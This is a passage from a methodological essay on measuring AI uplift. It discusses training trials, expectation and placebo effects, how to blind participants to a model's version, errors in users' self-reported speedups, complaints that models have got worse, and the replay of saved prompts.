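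Researchers can avoid this by randomising the training, as in the trial with Pakistani judges. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of teaching 431 students on an introductory programming course to prompt AI for help with learning instead of for finished solutions. They ranged from a two-sentence reminder to an exercise with several steps. The share of learning-oriented prompting rose by 8 to 51 percentage points, with larger gains from more demanding instruction, and the gains were still there six weeks later.

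So a brief lesson can greatly change how people prompt, and two groups with the same model and the same hours of use may differ widely if only one has had the lesson. However, the students' final examination marks did not differ between the four groups. Better prompting is an intermediate step, and an uplift study still has to measure the final work. This trial is also a limited guide to uplift because it taught prompts that help a student learn, which are not necessarily the ones that get the best work from an AI.

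In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of AI training on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all with access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. One group received ordinary instruction in Copilot's features. The other learned and practised treating the AI as a "thought partner", giving it context and feedback over several rounds. Everyone then wrote a response to concerns about the company's use of AI. The thought-partner group's best documents were better than the other group's best.

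Several features of the experiment weaken this result. The ordinary-instruction group took part in the morning and the thought-partner group in the afternoon, so the time of day could have made a difference. The analysis included only 210 of the 388 employees' individual documents, and more were missing from one group than from the other. An AI model graded the documents, and its grades were sensitive to length. The thought-partner group had also just finished a separate task in pairs under a strict procedure for using Copilot together, which many pairs could not follow because of technical and practical problems. That experience may have affected how they approached the second task, an effect called carryover. Farach and colleagues suspect carryover explains why this group's opinion of AI rose more during the session, as people may have been recovering from a frustrating start.

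Training can also change more than one input. The construction course taught students a method for prompting AI, which helped them learn engineering too. A researcher who gives such training to AI users but nothing comparable to the controls changes T₁ as well as I and K.

### Why hours of use are not enough

People need feedback to learn when an AI is wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) details the 74-study reanalysis that Max Planck Neuroscience summarised. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Of the 10 studies that gave feedback, only three looked at how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. The other seven reported an average over the whole session, which hides any learning within it.

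When the AI explained its answers and people were also told the correct ones, the human and AI together did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One interpretation is that an explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer until they have seen such explanations fail.

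Berger and colleagues could track learning directly in three studies with data on each case. People came to rely more on an AI that outperformed them, but only when they had useful information about its performance.

Hours of use are a crude measure of elicitation skill. A programmer whose code fails its tests learns within minutes that the AI made a mistake. Someone who uses AI to write strategy documents may never find out which of its claims were wrong, and could be much less skilled after the same number of hours. Uplift studies could record how often participants learn whether the AI was right, as well as their hours of use.

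### Long-standing and new users of Claude

AI companies can compare far more users than a trial can recruit. Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) used conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Among conversations about the same narrow kind of task, the gap was closer to 3 points. After further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the country, it was about 4 points.

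The long-standing users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude to improve a piece of work, and less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. This fits the idea that people learn to get more out of AI through experience, which Anthropic considers a plausible explanation.

Newer models do not explain the result, because both groups used Claude in the same week and the full adjustment controls for which model they chose. But among people using Claude in the same week, those with more experience always started earlier, so the comparison cannot separate what people learned from differences between those who sign up early and those who sign up later.

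Early users probably differed from the start. Anthropic suggests that they may have been more technical (programmers, for example). In its data, the schooling needed to understand a user's prompts also rises by almost a year for each year since the user signed up. A year of using a chatbot is unlikely to have that effect on someone's education, so the pattern more likely reflects who joined early and what they wanted to do.

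People who found Claude unhelpful may also have stopped using it, which would raise the average success rate of the remaining users even if nobody learned anything. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 60 percent of their conversations and half in 70 percent, for an average of 65 percent. If everyone in the less successful half quits within six months, the remaining users will average 70 percent. The gap between new and remaining users would then be 5 points, as large as the one Anthropic found before any adjustment.

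Comparing people within the same kind of task removes some of these differences, but two people who ask for a financial analysis may still differ in how well they understand finance. The measure of success is also indirect, since it is Claude's assessment of the conversation, not a check of the work's quality. Anthropic expects more data to help it separate learning from the other explanations. Following the same people for longer would show whether each of them improves, but they will also move to newer models during that time.

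### Whether skill carries over to the next model

Practice at the task remains useful when the model changes, unless the new model takes over that part of the work. Knowledge of the interface remains useful until the interface changes. Knowledge of the AI's strengths and failures may go out of date fastest. A user who has learned that a model makes mistakes in long calculations may keep checking every one, or doing them by hand, even with a new model that doesn't make those mistakes.

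The way people work with AI can also change. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that most use of Claude a year earlier had been conversation, but that sessions increasingly involved long tasks the model carries out with tools. Someone who became good at short exchanges would still know how to describe a problem clearly, but might have little practice in specifying several hours of work in advance or checking a large finished product. METR's first trial offers a little evidence about a similar change, from chatbots to an AI code editor. Becker and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the slowdown between developers with more and less experience of web chatbots, though 16 people are too few to rule out a difference.

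Incomplete transfer affects the measured difference between two models. Suppose newcomers have an uplift of 10 points with model A and 18 with model B. Experienced users of A have gained 7 points from general skill with AI and 5 from habits that suit only A, so their uplift is 22. On their first day with B they keep only the 7 points, so their uplift is 25. Once they have learned habits worth 5 points with B, it reaches 30. A study would measure a 3-point advantage for B on the day of the switch and an 8-point advantage a few months later.

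The 3 points are the model effect for experienced users who have not yet adapted to B. The 8 points also include what they learned about B after switching. A firm deciding whether to upgrade will care more about the 8 points if its staff will use B for a year, but it should compare them with what staff could have gained from more practice with A.

The training trials provide little evidence on whether skill with one model transfers to another. Farach and colleagues' experiment took place in a single day, and Xiao and colleagues tested whether students kept a way of prompting, but not whether it worked with another model. Researchers could test transfer by training a random half of their participants on an old model and then giving everyone a new one. If the trained half did better, at least some of the skill would have carried over. If they did worse, habits learned on the old model would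 be hurting their performance on the new one.

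## How expectations change performance, and how to hide the model's version

People who switch to a newer model usually know that it is newer. They may have read the announcement or heard colleagues praise it, so their expectations change along with the model. Write e for what people expect of the old model A and e′ for what they expect of the new model B. Even if their practice p and elicitation skill s stay the same, comparing the two models gives

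f(B, p, s, e′) − f(A, p, s, e)

which is the sum of two parts:

[f(B, p, s, e) − f(A, p, s, e)] + [f(B, p, s, e′) − f(B, p, s, e)]

The first bracket is the model effect and the second is an expectation effect. A control group without AI doesn't separate these effects, because subtracting its score from both results leaves the difference between the results unchanged.

### How beliefs affect results

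High expectations of an AI can change how hard people try and also make them persist longer with it. After a bad answer, someone who thinks the model is capable will try another prompt, while someone who thinks it is weak will do the work by hand. Persistence helps if the model can do the task and wastes time if it can't.

Beliefs also affect how much people trust the model's answers. Suppose people working alone get 60 percent of questions right, the model gets 80 percent right, and people adopt its answer on half of the questions, without being able to tell which of its answers are correct. They will score 70 percent. If they hear that the model is new and adopt its answers on 80 percent of the questions, they will score 76 percent with the same model. On questions where the model gets only 50 percent right and people alone still get 60 percent, the same extra trust would lower their score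 from 55 to 52 percent. Beliefs can also affect how much people delegate. People who think highly of a model may hand it a whole report instead of one paragraph, which saves more time if the report is good and wastes more if they find the mistakes late.

Finally, participants may feel pressure to behave as they think the experimenter hopes they will, which is called experimenter demand. Someone who guesses that a study is about the benefits of a new model may rate it generously or try harder with it. Ratings are more susceptible to this than measured performance, because participants can give any rating they like even when they can't solve harder problems.

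### Experiments with AI that does nothing

Medical researchers separate a drug's effect from the effect of believing in it by giving some patients a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. Researchers in human-computer interaction have adapted the idea by telling people about an AI system that doesn't exist.

Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, told players that a survival game had adaptive AI that would match the game world to their skill, but the game actually generated its world at random. Twenty-one students scored 119.9 on an immersion questionnaire after 20 minutes with the supposed AI, and 111.9 after 20 minutes without it. In a second experiment, 40 new players had one session each. The half who were told about the AI averaged 124.2, and the others averaged 116.0. Players also attributed chance events to the AI. Some thought it was leaving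 supplies where they needed them, and others thought it was sending more monsters.

These results are all ratings, because Denisova and Cairns did not measure how well people played. They recognised that players in the first experiment might have given the answers that seemed desirable. The second experiment removed the direct comparison between two sessions, but players who had heard about the AI could still guess what interested the researchers.

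Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) also measured performance in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. In their first experiment, they analysed 255 people who each unscrambled 20 words. They told one group that it would get no help, another that the software would adjust the difficulty based on errors, and a third that an AI would adjust it by reading stress from a webcam. All three groups got the same puzzles. The group told about error-based adjustment expected to do better than the no-help group and rated its own performance higher afterwards. The webcam group did not differ significantly from the no-help group on either rating.

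In the second experiment, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. Half started with the AI and half without. They expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 both times, yet rated their performance higher with the AI. People who expected a larger benefit tended to show a larger gain, with a correlation of 0.28. But the researchers didn't assign people their expectations, so some other difference between people could explain the correlation.

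In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to create low expectations. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and chose which of two letters it was. The researchers told 31 people that an AI adjusting the pace of the task had improved earlier users' performance, and told 33 that it had worsened performance and raised stress. Everyone then did the task both with the sham AI supposedly on and with it off. Both groups were optimistic about the AI. Participants' estimates of their own scores, made before and after the task, averaged 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without.

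This time measured performance also rose slightly. People responded 7 milliseconds faster with the sham AI and got 0.7 percentage points more answers right. The practice effect on speed was about three times as large, with responses 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

Experimenter demand may still explain the gain. Kloft and colleagues argue that it cannot, because people who had read the negative description should have tried to do worse. But someone who volunteers to test an AI system may assume the researchers hope it will help, whatever the instructions say. In an online follow-up with 90 participants, those who had to prove they understood the negative description no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, although they still expected to be faster and to do better overall. Researchers therefore can't rely on a modest description of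 a model to cancel high expectations.

A more recent test found higher expectations but no clear gain in performance. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) tested 28 students as they clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. They used it once as it was, once with supposed AI that predicted their movements, and once with supposed AI that read signals from a sensor on the hand. On a seven-point scale, their expected performance rose from 3.6 with the plain mouse to about 5.6 with either sham AI. Their later ratings of workload and usability did not differ significantly between the three conditions, although in interviews many described the "predictive" mouse as smoother or faster.

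The table shows measured performance in these experiments.

| Study | Measure | No AI | Sham AI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kosch and colleagues, first experiment | Puzzles solved | 70.6% | 71.1% (errors), 67.6% (webcam) |
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | Puzzles solved | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| Kloft and colleagues | Letters identified | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Kloft and colleagues | Response time | 611 ms | 604 ms |
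| von Felten and colleagues | Pointing speed, bits per second | 5.54 | 5.57 (predictive), 5.60 (sensor) |
| von Felten and colleagues | Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% (predictive), 9.0% (sensor) |

Belief in AI reliably raised people's expectations and often their ratings of the experience, but it had little or no effect on their performance. Most of these experiments, however, were too small to rule out an effect that would matter when comparing two models. A rough calculation from the published statistics for Kosch and colleagues' second experiment gives a 95 percent interval for the effect from about 5 percentage points worse to 6 better.

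A sham AI also produces no output for people to trust and can't do any of their work. These experiments can therefore show the effects of extra effort or persistence, but not of accepting more of a real model's answers or giving it more of the work.

### The same model with a newer or older name

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used working models and changed only what people believed about them. They randomly assigned each of 162 people in the United States to one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. A web page then introduced the model with a name, a release year and scores for its abilities. A third of participants saw accurate details, and the rest saw those of a stronger or weaker model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. Everyone used their model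 to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms.

Before using the model, people who overestimated it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 among those who underestimated it. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. Whether the model had met a person's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not.

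The quality of the work clearly depended on the real model, rising by about 0.44 standard deviations with each step up to a stronger one. Each step in the page's description of the model, from understated to accurate to overstated, added 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the description did not affect quality. However, a rough 95 percent interval for that 0.14 runs from −0.11 to 0.39, so the description may have had no effect, or one nearly as large as that of a stronger model. The grading was also noisy. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human raters, who agreed just as weakly with each other.

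How people worked seemed to differ more. On the acronym task, people with an oversold model sent more and shorter messages, and the acronyms they submitted were about twice as close to the model's wording. This fits the idea that they trusted it more. But nobody can undersell the weakest model or oversell the strongest, so two-thirds of the people with an oversold model had the weakest in its family, and two-thirds of those with an undersold model had the strongest. Some of the difference in behaviour may therefore come from the models themselves.

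Morabito and colleagues suggest why expectations might matter more on other tasks. When a user decides whether to take an AI's advice, the user's trust directly affects how many answers are right, whereas in joint writing the model supplies much of the text however the user feels about it. An uplift study in which participants have to catch a model's errors, such as one on medical diagnosis, is closer to the advice case.

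*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) also found that ratings followed the label. People in the United Kingdom chose between a model labelled with five stars for performance and one labelled with three, but both were GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 who also saw energy labels, 68 chose the three-star model, which had the better energy label. People who chose the three-star model were less satisfied, with a median rating of 5.33 against 6.00, and thought its quality was lower. Because participants chose their own label, the two groups may have differed beforehand. Klesel and Messer also did not grade the work itself.

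Ratings are weak evidence that a new model is better if the raters know it is new. The evidence on graded work is less worrying, but too weak for researchers to assume that knowing the version makes no difference.

### Hiding the version from participants

Researchers can rarely hide whether a participant has AI, but they can often hide which model it is. People with the old model then have the same reasons to expect help as people with the new one. The old model serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial, except that it also provides real help. Researchers have already hidden the version in an experiment with image-generating models.

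All participants should use the same interface, with a server sending each person's requests to their assigned model. Morabito and colleagues built a chat page like this. Features such as web search and file uploads should also be the same, unless they are part of the comparison. If only the server holds the list of assignments, the staff who answer participants' questions can't reveal which version someone is using.

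The models also need neutral names. Klesel and Messer called both of theirs "Gregale" to avoid associations with a brand. One shared name is safer than "Model 1" and "Model 2", which suggest an order. The introduction should omit release dates and test scores. Researchers can do all this without lying, since a consent form can say that participants will use one of two AI models and will find out which at the end.

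Participants may recognise a model's version from its speed and formatting even when its name is hidden. A newer model may pause for longer before answering, or write longer replies with more headings. Researchers can delay the faster model's replies to match the slower one's, and display both as plain text, but this can remove part of the difference they want to measure. If the new model takes 30 seconds longer to reply and a typical task needs 20 requests, delaying the old model adds 10 minutes to each task. That would be acceptable in a study of quality with a generous time limit, but it would distort the results of a study of how long work takes. For a study of that kind, it is better to leave the speeds unchanged and accept that some participants may recognise the model.

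The model may also identify itself. The researchers can give both models the same instruction not to reveal their name, maker or release date, and have the software remove such details from the replies. Before the trial, they should test this by asking the models directly and by asking about recent events, since knowing about last month's election, for example, would show that a model isn't two years old. The instruction might slightly change how the models behave, so the researchers should also check that both still do the task normally. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises monitoring compliance. Another reason to do so is that participants who paste their work into another chatbot can compare its answers with the ones they got.

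### Blinding graders and analysts

Graders should see the finished work in random order, without the participant's group, the chat log or the date. They may still recognise a model's style, especially if they use it themselves. It helps to put all the work into one format and to ask graders to guess the version after they have given their scores. The same precautions make sense when an AI does the grading. Morabito and colleagues say it is still unclear whether naming the model behind a piece of work changes an AI grader's score, but leaving the name out has no downside.

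Analysts make choices that can favour one model, such as which participants to exclude for careless work. A colleague can label the groups X and Y and withhold which model each group used until the analysts have settled the exclusions and the main calculation. Morabito and colleagues checked for careless or automated participants without knowing what each person believed about the model, and replaced ten before analysing any results.

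### Testing whether participants could tell

At the end, researchers can ask participants which version they think they had, how sure they are, and why. Suppose 100 people used the new model and 100 used the old one, with these invented results:

| | Guessed "new" | Guessed "old" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Had the new model | 62 | 38 |
| Had the old model | 44 | 56 |

In total, 118 of the 200 guesses were right, or 59 percent. If nobody could tell, about 50 percent would be right, with a standard error of

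√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The result is about 2.5 standard errors above chance, and pure guessing would produce a gap that large only about 1 percent of the time. Some participants could probably tell.

If a share k of people know the answer and the rest guess at random, the share of correct guesses is k + (1 − k)/2. Setting this equal to 0.59 gives an estimate of k = 0.18. This is also the difference between the two groups in the share who guessed "new", 62 percent minus 44 percent.

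Researchers need guesses from both groups to judge whether the blinding held. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in each group guess "new". In the group with the new model, 80 percent are right, which on its own would suggest that the blinding failed. But only 20 percent of the group with the old model are right, so overall accuracy is 50 percent. Participants guessed "new" because they liked the idea of having the new model. In a small trial, a result consistent with chance is not enough to show that the blinding held. If 24 of 40 participants guess correctly, that 60 percent is well within chance, but many of them could still have known which model they had.

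The guesses also help estimate roughly how much a leak could bias the measured difference between the models. Suppose people score 5 points higher when they believe they have the new model. If everyone knew their version, this would add 5 points to the difference. In the example, the belief is only 18 percentage points more common in the group with the new model, so it would add about 0.9 points.

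Participants may correctly guess that they had the new model because it helped them do well, even if the disguise worked. They should therefore guess before they see their scores, and give a reason. Asking for an extra guess after the first few minutes can show whether they recognised the model before they had results to judge by, though it may also make them more curious about the version.

For the same reason, researchers shouldn't repeat the analysis using only people who guessed wrong. Those people would mostly be the ones who did badly with the new model or well with the old one, so comparing the two groups could hide a real improvement.

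### When expectations belong in the result

Whether to hide the version depends on the study's question. An employer who wants to know how much a new model will help staff may leave the version visible, because staff will know which model they have at work. But the part of the gain that comes from expectations may not last. If a new model adds 6 points in a blinded trial and 9 in an open one run in the week of its release, the extra 3 points may disappear once the model is no longer new. Paskov and colleagues point out that expectations also make it harder to compare studies that introduce the AI differently.

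Researchers can measure both the blinded and the open difference between models by randomly assigning each participant a model and, separately, deciding at random whether to tell them its version. They then compare the models among participants who weren't told, which gives the blinded result, and among those who were, which gives the open one. Unlike the experiment with false labels, this design needs no deception, but it needs more people because it splits each model's users into two groups.

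Blinding can also make a study underestimate what a new model adds. Participants who don't know that the new model can work alone for several hours may give it only the short jobs that suited the old one. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving everyone the same suggestions for what to try, including some jobs that only the new model is likely to manage. People with the old model will then waste some time on jobs it can't do, so the suggestions should also explain when to give up.

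## Why people misjudge how much AI has improved

Trials are slow and expensive, so companies often ask their staff how much AI helps them. These estimates have their own errors, and they can rise or fall even when the model stays the same.

### Feeling faster while working more slowly

In METR's 2025 trial, developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Becker and colleagues report that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent before they started, and afterwards still estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists forecasting a cut of 39 percent and 54 machine learning specialists forecasting 38 percent. In a post about how it communicates its research, METR (2025) called people's poor estimates of their own speedup a much more robust takeaway than the slowdown itself.

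The developers judged time fairly well. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. Their own records of how long each task took showed a slowdown, yet they remembered a speedup. They misjudged the comparison because they had to imagine how long each task done with AI would have taken without it.

The developers may have mistaken less effort for less time. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another hadn't really thought about some of the problems, although a third noticed no difference. After the trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor, so they probably got something from it besides speed. They may also have forgotten the gaps in their work. In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting,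 waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. The trial did not test either explanation, and the developers may simply have repeated their original forecast, which was only 4 points higher than their later estimate.

People don't always overestimate how much AI helps them. Lobentanzer's *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which programmers built a simple web server 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot but estimated their gain at about 35 percent. The interval around the 56 percent runs from 21 to 89, so their estimate may have been about right. Lobentanzer also reports a study of 252 physicians who used AI to write their clinical notes. Of these, 86.5 percent believed it saved them time, but they were no more likely than the others to have saved any. Across 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants,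 *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) found that perceived effects were more positive than objectively measured ones.

The two programming trials suggest that the error in people's estimates of their own speed varies, which would distort estimates of progress. A constant error would cancel out when comparing one year with the next. Developers in the two trials believed they were 35 and 20 percent faster, a difference of 15 points, while the measured effects were about 75 points apart. Two trials with different people and tasks can't establish a rule, but self-reports like these would hide most of a real improvement.

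### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work, with three differently worded questions about value. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. For one of the value questions, respondents also recalled the gain for March 2025 and forecast it for March 2027. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

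Speed can rise more than value because people change what they work on. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour, and the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The same work now takes 6 hours instead of 8, a speed gain of 33 percent. If the engineer spends the spare 2 hours on four more pull requests, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed gain of 50 percent. The gain in value is between these two figures, because the engineer would not have written so many pull requests when each took an hour. If a day's value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, as in METR's illustration, it rises by 41 percent.

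The engineer's answer to a question about speed could therefore rise from 33 to 50 percent with no change in the model. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". For example, someone might spend a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and do the rest of their work at the usual speed. Even if nobody needed the website, they could truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30).

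The answers for 1.3, 2 and 2.5 times look like three points on a curve of AI progress, but respondents gave all three at one sitting, and only the middle one describes the present. The rise from 1.3 to 2 is a factor of about 1.54, which could have several sources:

- **Better models.** The tools of March 2026 were more capable than those of a year earlier.
- **Learning.** Respondents had used AI agents for programming for an average of only seven months, so many had not started in March 2025.
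- **Changed tasks.** By 2026 people had moved towards work that AI does well. That is a real gain in value, but it depends on the users' choices as well as on the model. Some respondents may also have answered the value question as if it were about speed.
- **Reconstructed memory.** Few people know what their gain was a year ago. They may start from today's figure and reduce it by however much they think AI has improved, in which case the answer repeats their belief about progress.

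If the model contributed a factor of 1.2, user learning 1.1, and changed tasks and memory 1.08 each, the product would be 1.54. People would give the same answers if the model alone had contributed 1.54. The forecast for 2027 shows only what people expect, so it adds no evidence.

METR has one check on the survey respondents' memories, which is that developers in its 2025 trial had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, or make them about 1.3 times as fast. The survey's recalled figure for that month matches what this different group believed at the time. This suggests that memory had not distorted the figure much. But the developers' forecast was wrong, so accurate recall would not make the survey figure a correct estimate of the speedup.

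Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied to its survey, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported gains of at least 10 times on two or more value questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's own staff reported lower gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may be correcting, perhaps too much, for the 2025 trial's finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Or their gains may really be lower, because AI helps less with their work or because they have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps most. METR weakly favors the view that its staff's answers are closer to the truth, but the survey can't settle this because nobody measured respondents' actual gains. If knowing about one trial did lower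 the staff's answers, news about AI could shift other people's answers too. A survey taken just after an impressive release might then show an improvement that hasn't occurred in the users' work.

### Complaints that a model has got worse

Users also report that a model has got worse, often when its developer says it hasn't changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether the users had changed instead. It used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, a tie or "both are bad". It included only votes where both models had fixed versions, which left 1,260,967 from May 2023 to August 2024.

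For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1 percent. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years to compare directly, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent on average. Voters became less willing to call either answer good enough, but those who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of 2024's data as at the start.

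Individual voters became harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Voters were not harsher right after seeing a strong model, so standards seem to rise slowly, with the general quality of AI. The models on the site improved greatly over the period. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. But the share of all votes that were "both are bad" went from 19.4 to 20.6 percent, so measuring progress by how often people were satisfied would have shown none.

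Users may also complain about a model because their requests have become harder. People who find that AI can fix a function soon ask it to redesign the program. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that users' prompts changed over time, and that a model trained on earlier prompts fell further behind one trained on current prompts as the months passed. Longer conversations may also lead to worse answers from the same model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an unchanged model lost accuracy as a conversation grew, although its replies still looked coherent.

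Harder requests explain little of the trend on Chatbot Arena. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and for conversation length, the monthly rise fell only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. For easy English prompts with a single exchange, it was 1.30 points. But the data didn't include the prompts, so the adjustments could have missed some change in difficulty. It's also unclear from the votes whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws.

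Users who complain that a model has got worse are sometimes right. Many said this of Anthropic's Claude in August and early September 2025, and Anthropic took too long to notice the problem. In a later account, which Willison quotes, the company blamed three infrastructure bugs and denied ever lowering quality to cope with demand. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and picked lower-quality responses too often. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

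In spring 2026, users again complained about quality, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. In March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and later that month a bug made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions. In April the company added an instruction to be brief, which made the code worse. Customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected, so a researcher who tested the model there would have found nothing wrong. A test therefore has to use the same product and settings as the people who are complaining.

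### Telling a fault from a higher standard

The test needs prompts and answers saved from before the complaints. Researchers run the old prompts again and ask graders to compare the new answers with the old ones, without telling them which are which. They also ask the people who originally rated the old answers to rate them again.

| If the cause is | Old prompts, run again | Old answers, rated again |
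|---|---|---|
| A fault in the system | Worse answers | Same ratings |
| Higher standards | Equally good answers | Lower ratings |
| Harder requests | Equally good answers | Same ratings |

More than one cause can operate at once, and intermittent faults are easy to miss. Suppose a model normally succeeds on 80 percent of prompts, and a fault halves that rate on 16 percent of requests. Overall success falls by 6.4 points, to 73.6 percent. A test with 100 prompts before the fault and 100 during it would often miss this drop, because the difference has a standard error of about 6 points. The test needs more prompts, spread over several days and the kinds of work people complain about. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the harm from the instruction to be brief, which showed up as a 3 percent drop on one evaluation in a broader set. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift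 in Language Models* (2026) similarly found a change in a model's behaviour that a single overall score would have missed. When its method finds no change, it also reports how large a change could have gone undetected, which a company should know before it tells users that nothing is wrong.

Researchers who have no saved answers can compare the model's ratings with those of other fixed models in the same months. Chen and colleagues examined 18 unchanged models this way, and 17 seemed to be getting significantly worse. Subtracting the trend among the other models reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. A fall in ratings across all the models is probably caused by the raters, while a fall for only one suggests a fault in that model.

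The same drift can affect uplift studies in which people grade the work. If graders expect more in the second year, they will mark down the newer model's results, and their scores will understate how much it improved. Researchers can prevent this by keeping the first year's work and having the same graders score both years' work together, in random order.

### Getting better answers from users

Asking about value as well as speed reduces the distortion from Cadillac tasks, but the answers depend on the wording. METR expected two of its value questions to be equivalent, but they gave noticeably different results. Surveys that track a trend should therefore keep the same wording. METR also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge employees' gains more accurately than the employees do.

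Surveying the same people again would directly measure errors in their memory. Suppose people report a gain of 2 times in March 2026 but, a year later, recall it as 1.6 times. A survey that relied on their recall would use the lower starting point and overstate the year's progress. The second survey would also test the forecast of 2.5 times, but it could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of users becoming more skilled.

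Transcripts record what people did with AI, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memory of it. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It measured working time from the timing of people's messages and had an AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the working time, depending on the person. When several of the staff estimated their own time savings for a few days, every estimate was lower than the figure from the transcripts.

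That doesn't prove the staff were too modest, because in 34 cases with human estimates, the AI model usually gave longer times than the humans did. The transcripts also left out work done without AI. Someone who is 4 times as fast for half the day and no faster for the rest is only 2.5 times as fast overall. METR therefore treats its figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Transcripts are good evidence of time spent with AI, but how long the work would have taken without it is still an estimate, whether a person or a model makes it.

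Researchers can use timed tasks to measure how much AI helps people instead of relying on people's own estimates. They could give some survey participants a set of similar tasks, randomly choose which ones they may do with AI, and then ask how much it helped. The difference between the participants' answers and the measured effect would show how far to trust their answers about the rest of their work. Researchers would need to repeat the exercise in each survey, because this difference may change as people gain experience and hear more about AI.

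## Replaying saved prompts on an old and a new model

In a method called replay, researchers save a person's prompts and send them to both the old and the new model. This is useful because the same person can't have a first week with each model, and it needs no new participants. If a prompt written for the old model gets a better result from the new one, the user can't be the reason, because the prompt is the same. Replay works well when each prompt stands alone, but less well in long conversations.

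### Ten attempts to copy an image

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, used replay to split the gain from a model upgrade. In December 2023 they recruited people online and randomly assigned each to one of three image generators, without telling them which: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden step in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt. The analysis covers 1,893 participants. The image models, from 2022 and 2023, are long out of date, so the experiment is now of interest mainly for its method.

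Each participant saw one of 15 target pictures and had 25 minutes to try to reproduce it, submitting at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The generators had no memory of earlier prompts, and participants knew this, so no prompt depended on an earlier one and all were suitable for replay.

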